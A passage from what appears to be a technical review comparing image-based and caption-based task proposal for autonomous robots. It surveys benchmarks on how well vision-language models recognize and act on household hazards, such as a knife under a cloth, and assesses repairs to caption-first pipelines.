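A team whose audit finds many omissions might consider giving the task proposer the photograph instead of the caption. Published comparisons are only a rough guide to how much this would help, because models do far better with images in some and better with text in others. Much of the disagreement comes from how complete the text was and whether the model that wrote it was given the question.

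### ViLa and one-way vision

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared the two kinds of planner on a real robot arm. They liken an LLM planner to a blind person who knows only what a sighted guide mentions, when the guide may not understand what the person is trying to do. In a robot, the guide is a separate vision module that sends information to the LLM but gets none back about which details the task requires. Hu and colleagues argue that this often leads to infeasible or unsafe plans.

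ViLa gives a photograph and a person's instruction to GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. GPT-4V writes a plan, and the robot carries out only the first step. The system then takes a new photograph, adds the completed step to the prompt and has GPT-4V write a new plan, repeating this until the model outputs "done."

Researchers compared ViLa with SayCan and Grounded Decoding, two methods that combine an LLM's probabilities with scores from an affordance model, which estimates what the robot can do in the current scene. Here, that model was an object detector. Every method attempted each of eight tasks ten times, with different arrangements and lighting. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a successful plan.

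| Task | What the planner had to work out | SayCan | Grounded Decoding | ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Chips | Whether the chips were in view or in a cabinet | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Bring Pepsi Can | Whether the can was in view or in the refrigerator | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Bring Empty Plate | What was on the plate | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Take Out Marvel Model | What was blocking a toy on a shelf | 0% | 10% | 70% |
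| Righteous Characters | Which toy figures were heroes | 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Pick Fresh Fruits | Which fruits were rotten or half-peeled | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Stack Plates Steadily | Which containers were larger | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Prepare Art Class | Which items were unsuitable for the class | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| All eight | | 13% | 20% | 80% |

The Bring Empty Plate task is the most similar to the example of the knife under the cloth. A person asks for the blue plate, which has one or two objects on it, and the robot should remove them before bringing the plate. In one attempt, SayCan had detected an apple, a banana and the plate, but it had no information about how they were arranged, so its first step was to pick up the plate with the fruit still on it. ViLa moved the fruit first. ViLa's prompt included an instruction for GPT-4V to remove anything blocking the target, but such an instruction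 helps only if the model can tell which objects are in the way.

In Prepare Art Class, a person asks the robot to prepare an area for children and put anything inappropriate in a box. A screwdriver and a fruit knife should go in the box, but the scissors should stay out because paper cuttings on the table suggest the children will need them. SayCan put the scissors in the box, while ViLa left them out.

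This is weaker evidence against captions because SayCan had evidently identified the scissors, and a caption that mentioned both scissors and paper cuttings might have been enough for an LLM that knew about the class. The task also doesn't measure the kind of safety that matters when a robot chooses its own practice. SayCan erred by being too cautious, and to succeed, the robot had to pick up a fruit knife, which AutoRT's rules would have forbidden.

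### What the ViLa comparison left uncontrolled

ViLa used GPT-4V, while the two baselines, SayCan and Grounded Decoding, used Llama 2 70B, an open text-only model. Both baselines need the probabilities that the LLM assigns to its words, which OpenAI's interface did not provide at the time. Some of the 60-point gap between ViLa and Grounded Decoding could therefore come from the difference in language models.

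The baselines also never received a full caption. A VLM could have written "an apple and a banana on a blue plate," which includes the information SayCan lacked. The result is therefore stronger evidence against bare object lists, such as the one in AutoRT's prompt for scripted picking, than against detailed captions.

Hu and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Most of the baselines' failures were "understanding errors," such as overlooking that one object blocked another, and fewer came from the detector missing an object. But the "understanding errors" category includes both failures caused by information missing from the LLM's input and the LLM's own mistakes. An audit should separate the two.

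A second set of experiments, on 16 simulated tabletop tasks, partly addresses the difference in models. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-4 and Llama 2 as planners without an affordance model. On new tasks with blocks and bowls, GPT-4 succeeded 22% of the time, Llama 2 20%, and ViLa 81%. On new tasks with letters, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both succeeded 15% of the time, and ViLa 82%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two LLMs are similar enough for a fair comparison, but missing visual information may have held both of them back. GPT-4 might have done much better than Llama 2 with a good description of the table.

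On the letter tasks, the simulator gave Grounded Decoding correct affordance scores, so detection errors could not lower its results. It still succeeded only 42% of the time on the new tasks, about half as often as ViLa. Either its weaker language model or the limited information in affordance scores could explain this gap.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues did hold the model fixed, comparing ViLa with a version that planned from the first photograph alone. New photographs raised the average success rate across four real tasks from 17.5% to 90%. In one of the tasks, a person took bags of chips back out of the box after the robot had packed them. The result shows the value of up-to-date information, but a pipeline that wrote a new caption after every step might gain much of the same benefit.

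In every ViLa experiment, a person had already chosen the task, which indicated what GPT-4V should look for in the image. An image-seeing task proposer lacks this guidance. Unlike a text-only LLM, though, it still has the photograph in its input when it evaluates a task such as "pick up the cloth," so it can use details that no caption writer would have known to include.

ViLa's percentages are now mainly of historical interest because VLMs have improved so much. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control a simulated arm from camera images without task-specific training. It averaged 22.5% across 42 tasks, while the best specially trained policy in the comparison averaged 19.3%.

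### SOAR: a VLM that checks a list of tasks

Some systems that collect robot data already choose tasks from images. In one, SOAR (2024), Zhou and colleagues had five small robot arms make more than 30,000 attempts over a few weeks. Training on the data raised the average success rate across ten scenes from 28% to 57%.

For SOAR, Zhou and colleagues wrote a list of tasks for each scene and used CogVLM, an open VLM, to judge which ones were currently possible. They did not let CogVLM propose tasks freely from the camera image because they found that it did not reliably account for what the robot could do. For example, it might suggest opening a microwave door that was out of reach.

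The appendix explains how this worked. GPT-4 first turned each task into a yes-or-no question. For "Put the green block into the brown bowl," the question was "Is the green block in the brown bowl?", and the task counted as feasible if the answer was no. CogVLM answered from the image in a sentence, and GPT-4 reduced the sentence to true or false. SOAR then scored each feasible task as

√(log(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)),

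where *n* is the number of attempts at that task and *N* is the number of attempts at all the feasible tasks. Since *N* is the same for every task, the system always chose the one it had attempted least.

In SOAR, "feasible" means only that the robot has not already done the task. If a knife were lying in the brown bowl, the green block would still be outside the bowl, so SOAR would still label the task feasible. CogVLM's answer might include the knife, but GPT-4 would drop that detail when it reduced the answer to true or false.

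SOAR therefore uses very little of the image when it chooses a task. In one of its scenes, the four tasks are putting a green block or a red fruit into a wooden bowl and taking either one out. The image can affect the choice only through CogVLM's answers about whether each object is in the bowl. Even a short caption could give a task proposer more information. An auditor who knew only that SOAR's VLM receives the image could easily assume that the system considers the whole scene.

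A narrow check like this can be enough when people control everything else. Zhou and colleagues chose the objects and the tasks, and they put plexiglass barriers around the tables so that nothing would fall off overnight. The objects they list for the ten scenes include blocks, bowls, a carrot and a cloth, but no knives.

### PlayWorld: new tasks from current images

PlayWorld (Yin et al., March 2026) gives its VLM more freedom by letting it write its own tasks from current camera images during unattended runs of up to eight hours.

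In the example prompt in the appendix, the VLM must propose a short task that rearranges objects inside a taped square on a table, such as putting one object on or near another. The prompt does not mention sharp, hot or fragile objects.

The prompt tells the VLM to ignore anything that is not on the table. This keeps the tasks relevant, but it could also exclude a clearly visible hazard. Suppose a cat is sitting on a chair against the table, within the arm's reach. The image includes the cat, but a VLM that follows the prompt closely would ignore it when choosing where to slide a block.

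The prompt also encourages vague wording, such as "object" in place of "block." Yin and colleagues do this deliberately, because unfamiliar wording makes the control model behave less predictably, which produces more of the slips, collisions and missed grasps that they want their video model to learn from. This is a clever way to get varied data with a towel or a plush toy. On the kitchen counter, however, "move the object near the mug" could send the gripper to the knife, even if the VLM had recognized the knife and was referring to the sponge. Seeing the image doesn't prevent this, because the information is lost when the VLM writes the instruction.

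The main experiments in the SOAR and PlayWorld papers do not measure how often the VLM recognizes a hazard. Zhou and colleagues did check how well CogVLM judged whether the robot had completed its task. It was correct in 79% of 546 hand-labeled attempts. It recognized every real success, but more than a third of the attempts it marked as successful had failed. CogVLM made these errors when given the image and a direct question about the objects, so an image-based check can be unreliable even in a simple scene.

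Yin and colleagues measured how well their video model predicted what would happen when the robot touched things, and whether it could help evaluate and improve control models. In the main experiments, the robot handled a bowl, a carrot, a toy bear, two blocks and a towel. Long unattended runs with these objects are weak evidence about how the proposer would treat a knife or a hot pan.

More recent systems also use VLMs to choose tasks or check results. Qin and colleagues describe Tether, which favors tasks with too few successful recordings and succeeded in 1,085 of 1,946 attempts. Zero2Skill examines images after each attempt and asks a person for help if too many retries fail. The survey's table compares data-collection systems by the type and amount of data they collected. It has no column for unsafe proposals, so it can't show whether moving from captions to images made the proposals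 safer.

### Studies in which text did better

In *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models*, Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan (2024) controlled the language model more carefully than Hu and colleagues did. They gave the LLM Flan-T5 a written description of a scene and gave the image to BLIP-2, a VLM built on Flan-T5. They also compared GPT-4 with GPT-4V. Most of the images were computer-generated, including those in CLEVR, which shows simple shapes such as cubes and spheres, and PTR, which shows furniture with several parts.

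The models usually did better with a text description than with the image. Flan-T5 beat BLIP-2 by 6 to 7 percentage points on CLEVR and by 17 to 18 on PTR, and GPT-4 beat GPT-4V by about 17 points on CLEVR. Guessing does not explain these results, since models given neither an image nor a description scored close to chance. With both the image and the description, GPT-4V scored about 2 points higher than GPT-4 with the description alone, but BLIP-2 gained no similar advantage.

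One explanation that Nagar and colleagues offer is that the visual part of a VLM extracts some details and passes them to the language model, which cannot get more. Hu and colleagues, in arguing for ViLa, identify the same weakness in systems that connect a detector to an LLM. Both accounts can be right, because either design can lose information before it reaches the part of the system that reasons.

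The descriptions in this study were much better than captions, though. For CLEVR, the LLM received a reference description, which was the record that the software had used to draw the image. One example gives the color, size, shape, material and exact coordinates of five objects, and lists which objects are to the left of, to the right of, in front of and behind each one. The study therefore shows that an LLM can reason well from complete text, but not that a VLM can write such text.

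Some descriptions nearly included the answer. In a printed PTR example, the question is how many objects are stable, and the description labels each of the four objects as stable or not. A model with the image has to judge stability from how the furniture is standing, but the LLM only has to count the labels. A similar record for the kitchen would state which objects were safe to move.

The results by question type fit this explanation. On CLEVR, text had the largest advantage on questions about whether something existed or what its attributes were, which the LLM could look up. On counting questions, BLIP-2 did better than Flan-T5.

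Nagar and colleagues also used GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, which seems more relevant to a robot. Flan-T5 answered 78.7% correctly from text, while BLIP-2 answered 56.8% correctly from the images. However, GQA's creators generated its questions from detailed records of the objects, attributes and relations in each photograph. If Flan-T5 received those records, its text contained the details the questions were about.

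### A text-only reasoner with strong captions

*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested captions written by VLMs. Four versions of Qwen2.5-VL described images from a collection of about 39,000 questions, and a text-only model with 8 billion parameters answered the questions from those descriptions.

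| Size of the captioning model (parameters) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 66.1% |
| 7 billion | 70.4% |
| 32 billion | 75.1% |
| 72 billion | 75.3% |

The reasoner never received an image, so this is good evidence that captions can preserve a lot of useful information. Better captioning models clearly helped at first, but the largest one improved on the next largest by only 0.2 points. The remaining errors may have come mostly from the reasoner, although the test does not separate its mistakes from errors caused by details missing from the captions.

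In their published captioning prompt, Tu and colleagues include the question and tell the VLM to focus on the most relevant details, such as labels, angles and measurements, and not to give the answer. About 80% of the questions were mathematical, and many of these concerned diagrams or charts. To find the length of a triangle's side, the reasoner may need only a few numbers and labels.

The experiment doesn't show that captions are better than images, because it includes no score for a model that answered the same questions directly from the images. Tu and colleagues advise against simply replacing images with captions when training a multimodal model, since the model would get no practice reading images.

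Instead, they trained a VLM to give similar answers whether it received the image or the caption. In a test on 1,000 visual mathematics questions, this reduced its errors from 308 to 264. By GPT-5's classification of the errors, mistakes in reading the image fell from about 158 to 121. Similar training without captions left 299 errors, and about the same share of them came from misreading the image. The trained VLM needs no caption when it answers, so developers can use captions to improve a model that still sees the image.

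### From complete descriptions to a cluttered counter

Complete descriptions are practical for small synthetic scenes, but they grow quickly as objects are added. Five objects form 10 pairs whose positions might matter, while 50 objects form 1,225. A crowded kitchen counter also has relations that CLEVR's records don't need, such as a cloth covering a blade or a cord running under a board. A caption of ordinary length has to leave out most of this information.

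The studies that favor text avoid this problem. Nagar and colleagues used complete descriptions, at least for the synthetic scenes, and Tu and colleagues gave the captioning model the question. A system that captions photographs of a real room before proposing tasks has neither a complete description nor a question to guide the caption.

The ViLa results have the opposite bias. The baselines received less information than a good caption would contain, and the tasks often depended on details that an object detector does not report. A modern VLM's caption would probably contain more than SayCan's list of objects but less than CLEVR's complete record.

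The audit relies on comparing the tasks that one multimodal model proposes from photographs with those it proposes from captions of the same scenes. None of the studies described here makes this comparison. CaptionQA uses images from robots, but it tests question answering.

In the closest test, by Kim, Min and Jung (described earlier), a small VLM scored only about 5 points higher with images than with its own captions. This difference is far smaller than the gap between ViLa and its baselines, so switching a task proposer from captions to images may help less than the ViLa results suggest. But the 5 points are an average over ordinary questions, and the difference could be much larger for the few that depend on what is under the cloth.

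## Hazards missed even with the image or a full description

A proposer that receives the photograph can still overlook the knife handle, or recognize the knife and propose lifting the cloth anyway. Several safety benchmarks give some idea of how often models make these mistakes. In most of them a person has already chosen the task, so they measure planning or inspection rather than task proposal. But some vary what the model receives, from images alone to a written record of the whole scene, which helps separate failing to notice a hazard from noticing it and proposing the task anyway.

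### Completing a task and completing it safely

*IS-BENCH* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs that control a simulated household robot in 161 scenarios containing 388 safety risks. At each step, the VLM receives an instruction such as "cook noodles," images from five cameras, a list of the objects it can handle and a record of its earlier actions. It then chooses its next action from 18 basic skills, such as opening or wiping something.

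Each risk has a safety condition that the simulator checks at a particular moment. About a quarter of the conditions must be met before a risky action, such as moving a bottle of oil off the stove before lighting the burner. The rest must be met afterward, such as turning the burner off. Checking only the final state would miss some errors, such as putting an apple on a dirty plate and wiping the plate later.

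Task success is the share of tasks that the robot completes, safely or not. Safe success is the share that it completes while meeting every safety condition its actions trigger. To measure risk awareness, the researchers ask the VLM to list the dangers before it starts, and GPT-4 compares the list with the known risks.

Lu and colleagues tested three kinds of safety reminder for the VLM: a general instruction to consider safety, an instruction to identify the risks before planning, and a statement of the safety conditions.

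| Model and reminder | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Conditions met before risky actions | Conditions met afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, identifies risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o, receives the conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
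| Gemini 2.5 Pro, identifies risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% | 89.0% |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o completed most tasks but violated at least one safety condition in more than half of those it completed. The commercial models' success rates are all multiples of 1/80, so these models probably attempted only 80 of the scenarios. If so, GPT-4o completed 65 tasks, 27 of them safely.

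The conditions that apply before an action are the most relevant to the knife, because the robot has to notice something in the scene to meet them. It can often meet the conditions that apply afterward from its action history alone. For example, if it has turned on a stove, it should eventually turn it off. GPT-4o met only about one in six of the before-action conditions when given a general reminder, but nearly all of them when the prompt stated them. It could evidently plan around a risk that someone had pointed out, but a robot that chooses its own tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen has no list of the risks there.

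None of the figures in the table involve knives. Lu and colleagues found it hard to write the rules about sharp objects as conditions a simulator could check, so they used those rules only in the awareness test.

### Adding boxes, captions and scene records to the images

Lu and colleagues also tested giving the VLM boxes around the visible objects that the robot could handle, along with the images and the general reminder. The boxes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's risk awareness from 47.8% to 65.7%, and the average gain across models was 13.5 percentage points. The boxes contained no warnings and marked only objects that were already in view, so they probably helped the models locate things they would otherwise have overlooked. The main results also give 65.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that those experiments included boxes. Other location data may help too. In *Assessing Vision-Language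 Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) found that readings from a robot's motion sensors and laser scanner could improve predictions of danger during navigation, depending on the model.

When each VLM wrote a description of the scene and then received it together with the images, awareness of hazards fell for most models, including GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues suggest that the captions failed to capture the precise relations between objects that make a scene dangerous. This may be true, but it can't fully explain the fall, because the models still had the images. They may have relied on the captions at the expense of the images, or the captions may have contained errors.

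The captioning prompt gave the VLM more help than a caption-first pipeline could, because it included the task, the relevant objects, the goal and an instruction to look for hazards. It also ended with an instruction to output only "safety tips," apparently left over from another prompt, so some captions may not have been ordinary descriptions.

The simulator's own record of where everything was at the start worked much better, raising safe success and the share of conditions met before risky actions. Lu and colleagues warn that the record may reveal the risk. If a short text mentions a bottle of oil on the stove, a model hardly needs to search the scene for fire hazards. Such a hint would help a robot, but the VLM would have to write it from the photograph.

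Every condition in this test included the images, so the results show the effect of adding a caption to an image, not of replacing the image with a caption. A caption-only condition would have been closer to a caption-first pipeline, although even then the VLM would have known the task before describing the scene.

### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

IS-Bench can't always show whether an unsafe plan began with a failure to recognize the hazard. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition and action separately. It adds six kinds of hazard to 30 simulated kitchens, including metal in a microwave, a phone in a sink, a lit burner and an open refrigerator. In the recognition test, the model acts as a safety judge and has to identify any hazard in the scene. In the action test, the model is partway through a household task and has to choose the next step,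 with instructions to deal with any hazard first.

The models took both tests with the image alone and with the image plus a text record of the visible objects and their states. In the action test, they also received the correct history of earlier steps, so a planning mistake could not prevent them from reaching the hazard.

| Model | Recognizes hazard, image only | Recognizes hazard, image and text | Corrects hazard, image only | Corrects hazard, image and text |
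|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 92.5% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 41.5% | 77.9% | 20.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 39.5% | 60.8% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 35.1% | 57.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to recognize almost half of the hazards from the image. An accurate text description largely solved that problem, but the model still corrected only 60.1% of the hazards. The researchers tested it on only 100 examples because of the cost, so its results are less certain than the others.

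The averages combine hazards with very different results. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition of metal in the microwave rose from 28.6% to 100% and its correction rate from 14.3% to 92.9%, so the main difficulty was perceiving the metal. For a cabinet left open, text raised recognition from 29.4% to 76.5%, but the correction rate stayed at 11.8%. The model recognized a lit burner every time from the image alone but turned it off only 29.4% of the time. When the text also recorded that the burner was on, the model turned it off every time. So stating a visible fact in text can make a model more likely to act on it, even when the model can already recognize it from the image.

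Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also examined 162 responses by hand. In 55 of them, the model identified the hazard when judging safety but ignored it when planning, and in 43 it missed the hazard in both tests. In one example, a model reported a phone in the sink when asked about safety. When asked for its next step, it stated that there were no hazards and turned on the tap.

One explanation is that the assigned task distracts the model, so the researchers had one copy of a model judge the scene and pass its answer to a second copy, which planned the next step. When both copies had the text record, this raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's average correction rate from 19.7% to 32.5%. The rate rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for metal in the microwave but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for lit burners.

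A judge can also report hazards too often. When the researchers had added no hazard, Gemini 2.5 Pro still reported one 94.2% of the time from the image and 87.1% with text. Some of these kitchens may have contained other dangers, but a proposer that objected this often would have few tasks left to suggest.

The correction rates probably understate how well a task proposer would do. In SafetyALFRED, the model has to interrupt its task and choose the one action that removes the hazard. A proposer with no assigned task can leave the cloth alone and suggest moving the sponge. But it still has to connect the knife with the cloth, and the phone example shows that a model can recognize an object without making this kind of connection.

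### When the text contains every relevant fact

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tests models without images. The models receive a structured text record of every object in a simulated home, with properties such as material, temperature and cleanliness. The record contains facts that an ordinary photograph often can't show, such as whether a burner is still hot. It is similar to the reference description in an audit, so an incomplete caption can't explain a model's failure with this record.

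In the first of two tests, a model judges whether a single action in a particular scene, such as wiping a burner, is safe. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of 500 unsafe actions but also rejected 22.7% of 500 safe ones. In the second test, the model must produce a complete plan for each of 243 tasks, set in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. A robot asked to microwave a slice of potato may find a metal spoon in the microwave, a dirty plate and a potato that is past its date.

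Gemini 3 Pro completed 93.4% of these tasks with the basic prompt, but only 35.8% safely. Part of the drop comes from the number of hazards. If a plan had to avoid 12 independent hazards and the model avoided each one 92% of the time, about 37% of its plans would be free of hazards, close to Gemini 3 Pro's actual rate of 37.5%. If it avoided each hazard 99.2% of the time, as its score on single actions might suggest, 91% of its plans would be free of hazards. This calculation is rough because a plan may never encounter some of the hazards, but it suggests that the model handled each hazard less reliably while planning than when asked about it directly.

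Picking up a cloth exposes a robot to fewer hazards than cooking a meal, so a robot that proposes short tasks will probably choose safe ones more often than the planning scores suggest. But if it attempts hundreds of tasks a day, it will still encounter many hazards.

Better prompts helped Gemini 3 Pro considerably. Its safe success rose to 58.0% with example plans that avoided hazards, to 67.5% with written safety guidelines instead, and to 76.1% with both. It rose to 78.2% when the model also reviewed its plan before carrying it out. However, the guidelines summarized the benchmark's own hazards, and a robot in a new home would not have guidelines that matched its surroundings so closely. Guidelines alone also did little for some models, raising Qwen2.5-72B's safe success only from 16.1% to 18.5%.

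The length of the description may also matter. Farag and colleagues count about eight objects in an IS-Bench scene, so a hazard stands out in a text description. In CAPSafe, the spoon is one of nearly a hundred entries. A caption that listed everything on a crowded counter would include the knife, but the LLM could still fail to connect the knife with the task.

### Newer models searching a home for hazards

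Most of the models tested in IS-Bench and SafetyALFRED are now old. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), whose current version includes some 2026 models, had VLMs explore simulated rooms and report any hazards they found. The VLMs received only first-person images and had no household task to do at the same time. The benchmark contains 3,000 hazards across 1,000 inspections of up to 20 steps each. The hazards include flammable objects near a stove, objects that could fall and knives within a child's reach.

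| Inspector | Share of reports that were correct | Share of hazards found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4% | 29.9% | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 30.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 19.3% | 27.1 |

A person who inspected a sample of 50 scenes found nearly all the hazards, so the images contained enough information to identify them. GPT-5.5 found less than a third of the hazards, and only 14.8% of those in the child-safety category, which includes knives. A fairly recent model can therefore miss most hazards even when given the image, though these results don't compare images with captions.

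To build the benchmark, Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to select scenes in which the hazard was clearly visible. They gave it ten views and told it which objects and danger to check. A person reviewed 116 of the selected hazards and found no errors. GPT-5.5 could therefore confirm these hazards when told what to look for, but it missed most of them when exploring by itself. The lack of a hint may help explain the misses, but the available views also differed between the two conditions.

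The model missed some hazards because it never looked in their direction. Restricting GPT-5.5 to a single view lowered its F1 from 30.8 to 23.0, and the same restriction lowered Seed-2.0-Pro's from 34.7 to 17.8. A task proposer that works from one photograph has the same limitation.

Training helped more than switching to a larger model. Training on recorded inspections of other simulated homes raised the F1 of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL from 18.7 to 45.3, well above that of GPT-5.5. The model may have learned to explore and recognize hazards better, or it may have learned which arrangements the benchmark counts as hazards. Either way, before this training it was not using all the information in the images.

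### Visual tokens are a form of compression too

A proposer that sees the image works from the same kind of visual tokens as a captioning VLM. If X is the photograph, Z the tokens and T the proposed task, the chain is X → Z → T, and the data processing inequality gives I(X;T) ≤ I(X;Z). A caption-first pipeline with the same vision component adds a caption C, so its chain is X → Z → C → T. The caption can't contain more information about the photograph than the tokens do, so captioning compresses that information a second time.

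Compressing an image into visual tokens can remove fine detail. *ResVision* (2026) tested a recent open model, Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next, with stripes of different widths. Soon after the image entered the model, a simple statistical readout could recover patterns with more than 16 pairs of light and dark stripes per token. In the finished visual tokens, it could recover only patterns with fewer than about 0.77 pairs per token. The language model may extract more than this readout can, but a thin cord or the edge of a blade could lose detail in the same way.

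A language model can also fail to use information that is present in the visual tokens. In another experiment, *ResVision* used images of 6 to 20 objects spread across ten token positions. A readout trained on the visual tokens recovered the correct count every time. The language model counted correctly at least 93.3% of the time when there were fewer objects than positions, but only 26.7% of the time with ten objects and never with more.

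Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, found a similar problem with small objects in large photographs. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, converts a 4K image into about 8,100 tokens, and the relevant object may occupy only a handful. With only the tokens covering that object, the model answered 60.7% of questions correctly, about the same as the 60.1% it got with all of them. With the same number of tokens from elsewhere in the image, it answered 38.0% correctly. The visual tokens had preserved the evidence, so the difficulty was finding it among thousands of other tokens. The model also focused less on the evidence as its reasoning grew longer.

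These findings are compatible because the striped patterns were often finer than a token, while the objects in the photographs were usually large enough for the tokens to keep some information about them. The knife handle from the earlier example falls between these cases, as it would touch only two to six of the photograph's 1,200 tokens. Those tokens may represent the handle poorly, and the model may not use that information.

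Even so, visual tokens cover the whole photograph, including details people don't normally mention, and the proposer can still use them after it has thought of a task.

### Not seen, not written down or not acted on

A robot can lift the cloth off the knife for different reasons, and giving it the image instead of the caption removes only one of them.

| Failure | Example | Does giving the proposer the image prevent it? |
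|---|---|---|
| The hazard is not seen | The VLM doesn't recognize the knife handle | No, unless the proposer's model recognizes more than the captioning VLM |
| The hazard is not written down | The VLM recognizes the knife but leaves it out of the caption | Yes, because the proposer doesn't depend on the caption |
| The hazard is not acted on | The proposer has identified the knife but still suggests lifting the cloth | No |

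In the 200-hazard audit, the image could therefore help directly with the 40 hazards that the VLM recognized but did not mention. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the VLM recognized those hazards when asked directly, and both SafetyALFRED and HomeSafeBench suggest that models overlook many such hazards when they are not asked. A caption that mentions the knife may even work better than the image, since SafetyALFRED's models were more likely to turn off a burner when the text recorded that it was on.

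When a model proposes tasks directly from an image, there is no caption to check, but an auditor can still ask the model directly about sharp objects. If it suggests lifting the cloth yet reports the knife when asked, it can recognize the knife but did not consider it when choosing the task.

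## Repairing a caption-first pipeline

The smallest repair to a caption-first pipeline is to improve the caption. A team can also let the LLM ask a VLM questions about the photograph, give the photograph to the task filter, or replace the pipeline with a proposer that sees the image. The pipeline mishandled 86 of the 200 hazards in the audit. The VLM failed to recognize 40 and left another 40 out of the caption, and the proposer ignored 6 that the caption named. The table gives the maximum number of failures each repair could prevent with the same VLM.

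| Repair | Failures it could prevent | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the caption | 38 | Prompt testing or training | The VLM still has to guess which details will matter |
| Let the LLM ask about the image | 46 | Extra VLM calls for every task | The questions miss the hazard, or the VLM answers wrongly |
| Give the task filter the image | 46 | Another model to run, and false alarms | The filter overlooks the hazard or rejects too many safe tasks |
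| Use an image-seeing proposer | 38 | A new design and a new audit | The model doesn't consider a hazard it could recognize |

The figures for a better caption and a new proposer are based on the assumption that the proposer would still ignore 5% of identified hazards, as the LLM did in the audit. A check after the proposal could catch those as well. None of the repairs helps with the 40 hazards that the VLM can't recognize.

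### Improving the caption

Before training anything, the team should read the captioning prompt for rules that could remove hazards. The extraction prompt in *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has two such rules, a "Maximum of 10 items" and an instruction to the VLM to "Omit anything uncertain, ambiguous, or speculative." The prompt also orders the list by importance, with the main object first and "safety-relevant context" last.

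These rules are reasonable for the prompt's actual purpose. Wen and colleagues use the prompt offline to build a dictionary of concepts, such as "knife" and "gasoline," that they can detect and weaken inside a robot's control model. The VLM receives the task along with the image, and if it leaves a knife out of one list, it will probably include one for another image.

In a prompt that feeds a task proposer, the same rules could discard the knife in two ways. Suppose the counter holds ten other objects as well as the partly covered knife. If the VLM identifies the knife confidently but lists it last, the ten-item limit removes it. If only a dark handle is visible and the VLM can't confidently identify what it belongs to, the rule about uncertainty removes it even when the list has room.

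A safer prompt would include a separate field for possible hazards, with no length limit, and tell the VLM to mark uncertain identifications, as in "possible knife handle, partly under the gray cloth." The team should test any such change, since Yang and colleagues found that listing categories in the prompt often made captions less useful.

Training can also make captions more complete. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this without any new human-written captions. For each training image, the VLM writes five captions. For each caption, a search program finds the five most similar captions in a large collection of captioned images and retrieves their images. A vague caption such as "a kitchen counter" should retrieve counters of many kinds, while a detailed one should retrieve images that resemble each other. If the detailed caption is also accurate, those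 images should resemble the original photograph.

The reward adds these two kinds of similarity. The first comes from averaging the numerical representations of the five retrieved images and taking the length of the result, which is 1 if they all match. The second is how similar each retrieved image is to the original, weighted 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down the search results. Training then makes the VLM more likely to write captions that score above the average for their image.

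After this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions of 500 COCO photographs named 75.9% of the objects in the human descriptions, up from 55.7%. Precision, the share of named objects that matched the descriptions, fell only from 82.4% to 80.3%. The score on questions about relations between objects rose from 23.8% to 44.2%. The training against hallucination described earlier had almost the opposite effect, making several models name fewer objects.

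The method therefore removed about 46% of the object omissions. If it did the same for hazards that the VLM recognizes but doesn't name, the captions in the audit would mention about 18 more of the 40. That estimate may be optimistic, because Jia and colleagues did not test robot scenes or hazards, and their reward compares whole images. A knife handle that covers 400 of a photograph's 1.2 million pixels may hardly affect which images the search returns, so the VLM would gain little reward for mentioning it. Even after training, the captions failed on more than half of the questions about relations, the category that includes a knife being under a cloth.

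### A second look after the proposal

However good the caption is, the VLM writes it before any task exists. The system can look at the photograph again once it has a task:

1. The caption mentions a sponge, a white mug and a gray cloth, and the LLM proposes "wipe the counter with the cloth."
2. The system works out what the task would move (the cloth) and where the arm would go (across the counter).
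3. It sends the photograph back to the VLM with questions about those places, such as what lies under or against the cloth and what the arm would touch on its way.
4. The VLM reports a dark handle sticking out from under the cloth.
5. The system rejects the task and has the LLM propose another.

The questions in step 3 did not exist when the VLM wrote the caption. They also leave the VLM much less to check, since only 49 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 objects include the cloth.

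The second look also loosens the limit that the data processing inequality puts on the pipeline. If A is the VLM's answer and D is the decision to accept or reject, then I(X;D) ≤ I(X;C,A). The decision can depend on facts about the photograph X that appear in the answer but not in the caption C.

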